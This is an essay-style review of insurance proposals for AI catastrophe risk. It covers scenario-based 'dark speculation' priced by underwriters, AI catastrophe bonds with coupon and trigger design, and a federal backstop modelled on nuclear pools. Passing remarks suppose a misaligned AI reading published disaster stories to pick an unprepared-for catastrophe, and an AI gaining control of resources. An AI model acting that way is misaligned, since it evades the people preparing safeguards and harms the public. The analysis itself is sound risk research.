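An expert survey can ask only about disasters that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to find more of them, which they call dark speculation. It builds on an exercise in the terrorism programme, in which the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. In one version, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Dark speculation would make this a continuing process:

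1. One team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate its probability and the losses.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. An agency combines the figures into an overall estimate.
5. The agency publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. The writers begin another story.

In the paper's AI example, a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the system shuts down. These details are much more useful to an underwriter than the phrase "AI-assisted terrorism". The example also shows where somebody could have stopped the attack, such as by noticing the terrorist's questions to the model.

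The process sorts events into three classes. Observed events have happened, imagined events have been described but have not happened, and unimagined events are ones that nobody has thought of. Each new story moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one.

The loss model treats catastrophes as random jumps. If a kind of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and does ξ of damage each time, its expected yearly loss is λξ. Leaving out gradual losses, the combined estimate is

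λ<sub>*O*</sub>ξ<sub>*O*</sub> + λ<sub>*I*</sub>ξ<sub>*I*</sub>,

where *O* stands for observed events and *I* for imagined ones. Suppose AI systems cause three intrusions a year that cost $10 million each, and underwriters give an imagined $100 billion catastrophe a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. The two parts are $30 million and $100 million, so the estimate is $130 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies mainly on past events and takes account of an imagined one only with probability π. That analyst's estimate is lower by (1 − π)λ<sub>*I*</sub>ξ<sub>*I*</sub> on average. If π is 0.2, the estimate is $50 million, which is $80 million less. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary from year to year.

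This is an improvement only if the underwriters' figures are roughly right. If the true chance of the imagined catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the correct total would be $40 million, and the analyst who ignored most of the speculation would be much closer. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose, not how likely the attack is. The exercise therefore offers little reassurance about AI catastrophes, whose likelihood is harder to estimate than the losses.

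Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories could inflate the estimates, so they keep the writers and underwriters apart. Underwriters can then give a dramatic story a very low probability. Their model assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely, but they accept that catastrophes may come in clusters. A misaligned AI system might also read the published stories and choose something that nobody had prepared for.

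Dark speculation can't put a number on events nobody has imagined, because an underwriter needs a description before estimating anything. A team that finds a hundred new dangers still won't know how many remain, and might wrongly conclude from its long list that it had covered nearly everything. The method does reduce ignorance, but underwriters still have to estimate each danger it finds, with the same uncertainty as before. It is also still only a model. Nobody appears to have tried it on AI losses, and Carpenter and colleagues say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

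### Selling the risk to investors

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes letting investors set the price through a version of the catastrophe bonds that insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put, say, $100 million into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a specified AI disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

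The coupon has to cover the expected loss and compensate investors for taking the risk. If *e* is the expected yearly loss as a share of the money invested, and *m* is the multiple of it that investors want as compensation, the coupon is

*e* + *me*.

Reti and Weil assume *e* is 2 per cent and *m* is between 4 and 6, so the coupon is 10 to 14 per cent. They would add a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Nobody has built this index yet, though testing organisations already do some of the necessary work.

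The contract also needs a trigger for payment. Investors could lose their money when a court awards damages, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the harm. A third option is to pay out once total losses from AI across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments about which developer was responsible but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over the others. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court has confirmed liability.

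A market price would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't reveal the probability of a catastrophe. A 12 per cent coupon on an AI bond could mean that investors expect to lose 2 per cent a year and want another 10 per cent for bearing the risk, or that they expect to lose 4 per cent and want another 8. They would probably want extra compensation for AI bonds in any case, because their technology shares might also crash in an AI disaster. Like the price of Anthropic's shares, the bond's price would not measure the risk of extinction.

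Reti and Weil suggest that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or trust the safety index. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and might benefit from such a market.

The bonds would also be small at first. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which Reti and Weil think might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. Even $5 billion is only a twentieth of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe. A surcharge that doubled a developer's $10 million payment would hardly influence a company that could lose over $1 billion from a month's delay.

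### A federal backstop

Several American proposals would have the government cover losses that insurers, developers and investors can't. The AIUC report suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS would put a federal backstop above both, but wants Congress only to prepare it until there are enough data on losses to design it well.

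An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool, each would owe up to $4 billion, compared with about $166 million for each reactor. The richest developers could pay this, but a smaller one might go bankrupt paying for a rival's accident.

The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. A nuclear accident happens at a known site, but one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers' exposure to AI agents is concentrated in four kinds of policy, including cyber and general liability. Someone would have to decide which claims across these policies came from the same failure. CSIS warns that vague wording could lead to years of litigation, as it did after the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017. The drug company Merck and its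 insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and did not settle until 2024.

The backstop was still only a proposal when CSIS recommended it in September 2026. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a bipartisan draft law that two House members released in June. Its list of the draft's main provisions includes safety testing, audits and whistleblower protection, but no backstop. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expected conflicts over who would pay.

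Some scholars doubt that a backstop is needed. The insurance law experts Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI were exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. This understates the cost, because a government promise to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent would have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, even though it would probably go decades without a payment. The promise might also lead developers to take less care, even if the government never had to pay.

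The main objection to a backstop is that it subsidises the danger, but developers may already have much of this subsidy. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so they already back dangerous industries without charging for it. With a formal backstop, they could at least charge a fee. If the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe were between 0.01 and 1 per cent a year, a fair annual fee for the whole industry would be between $100 million and $10 billion. Nobody could defend an exact figure in that range, but $100 million would be closer to a fair price than nothing, and developers could hardly call it excessive.
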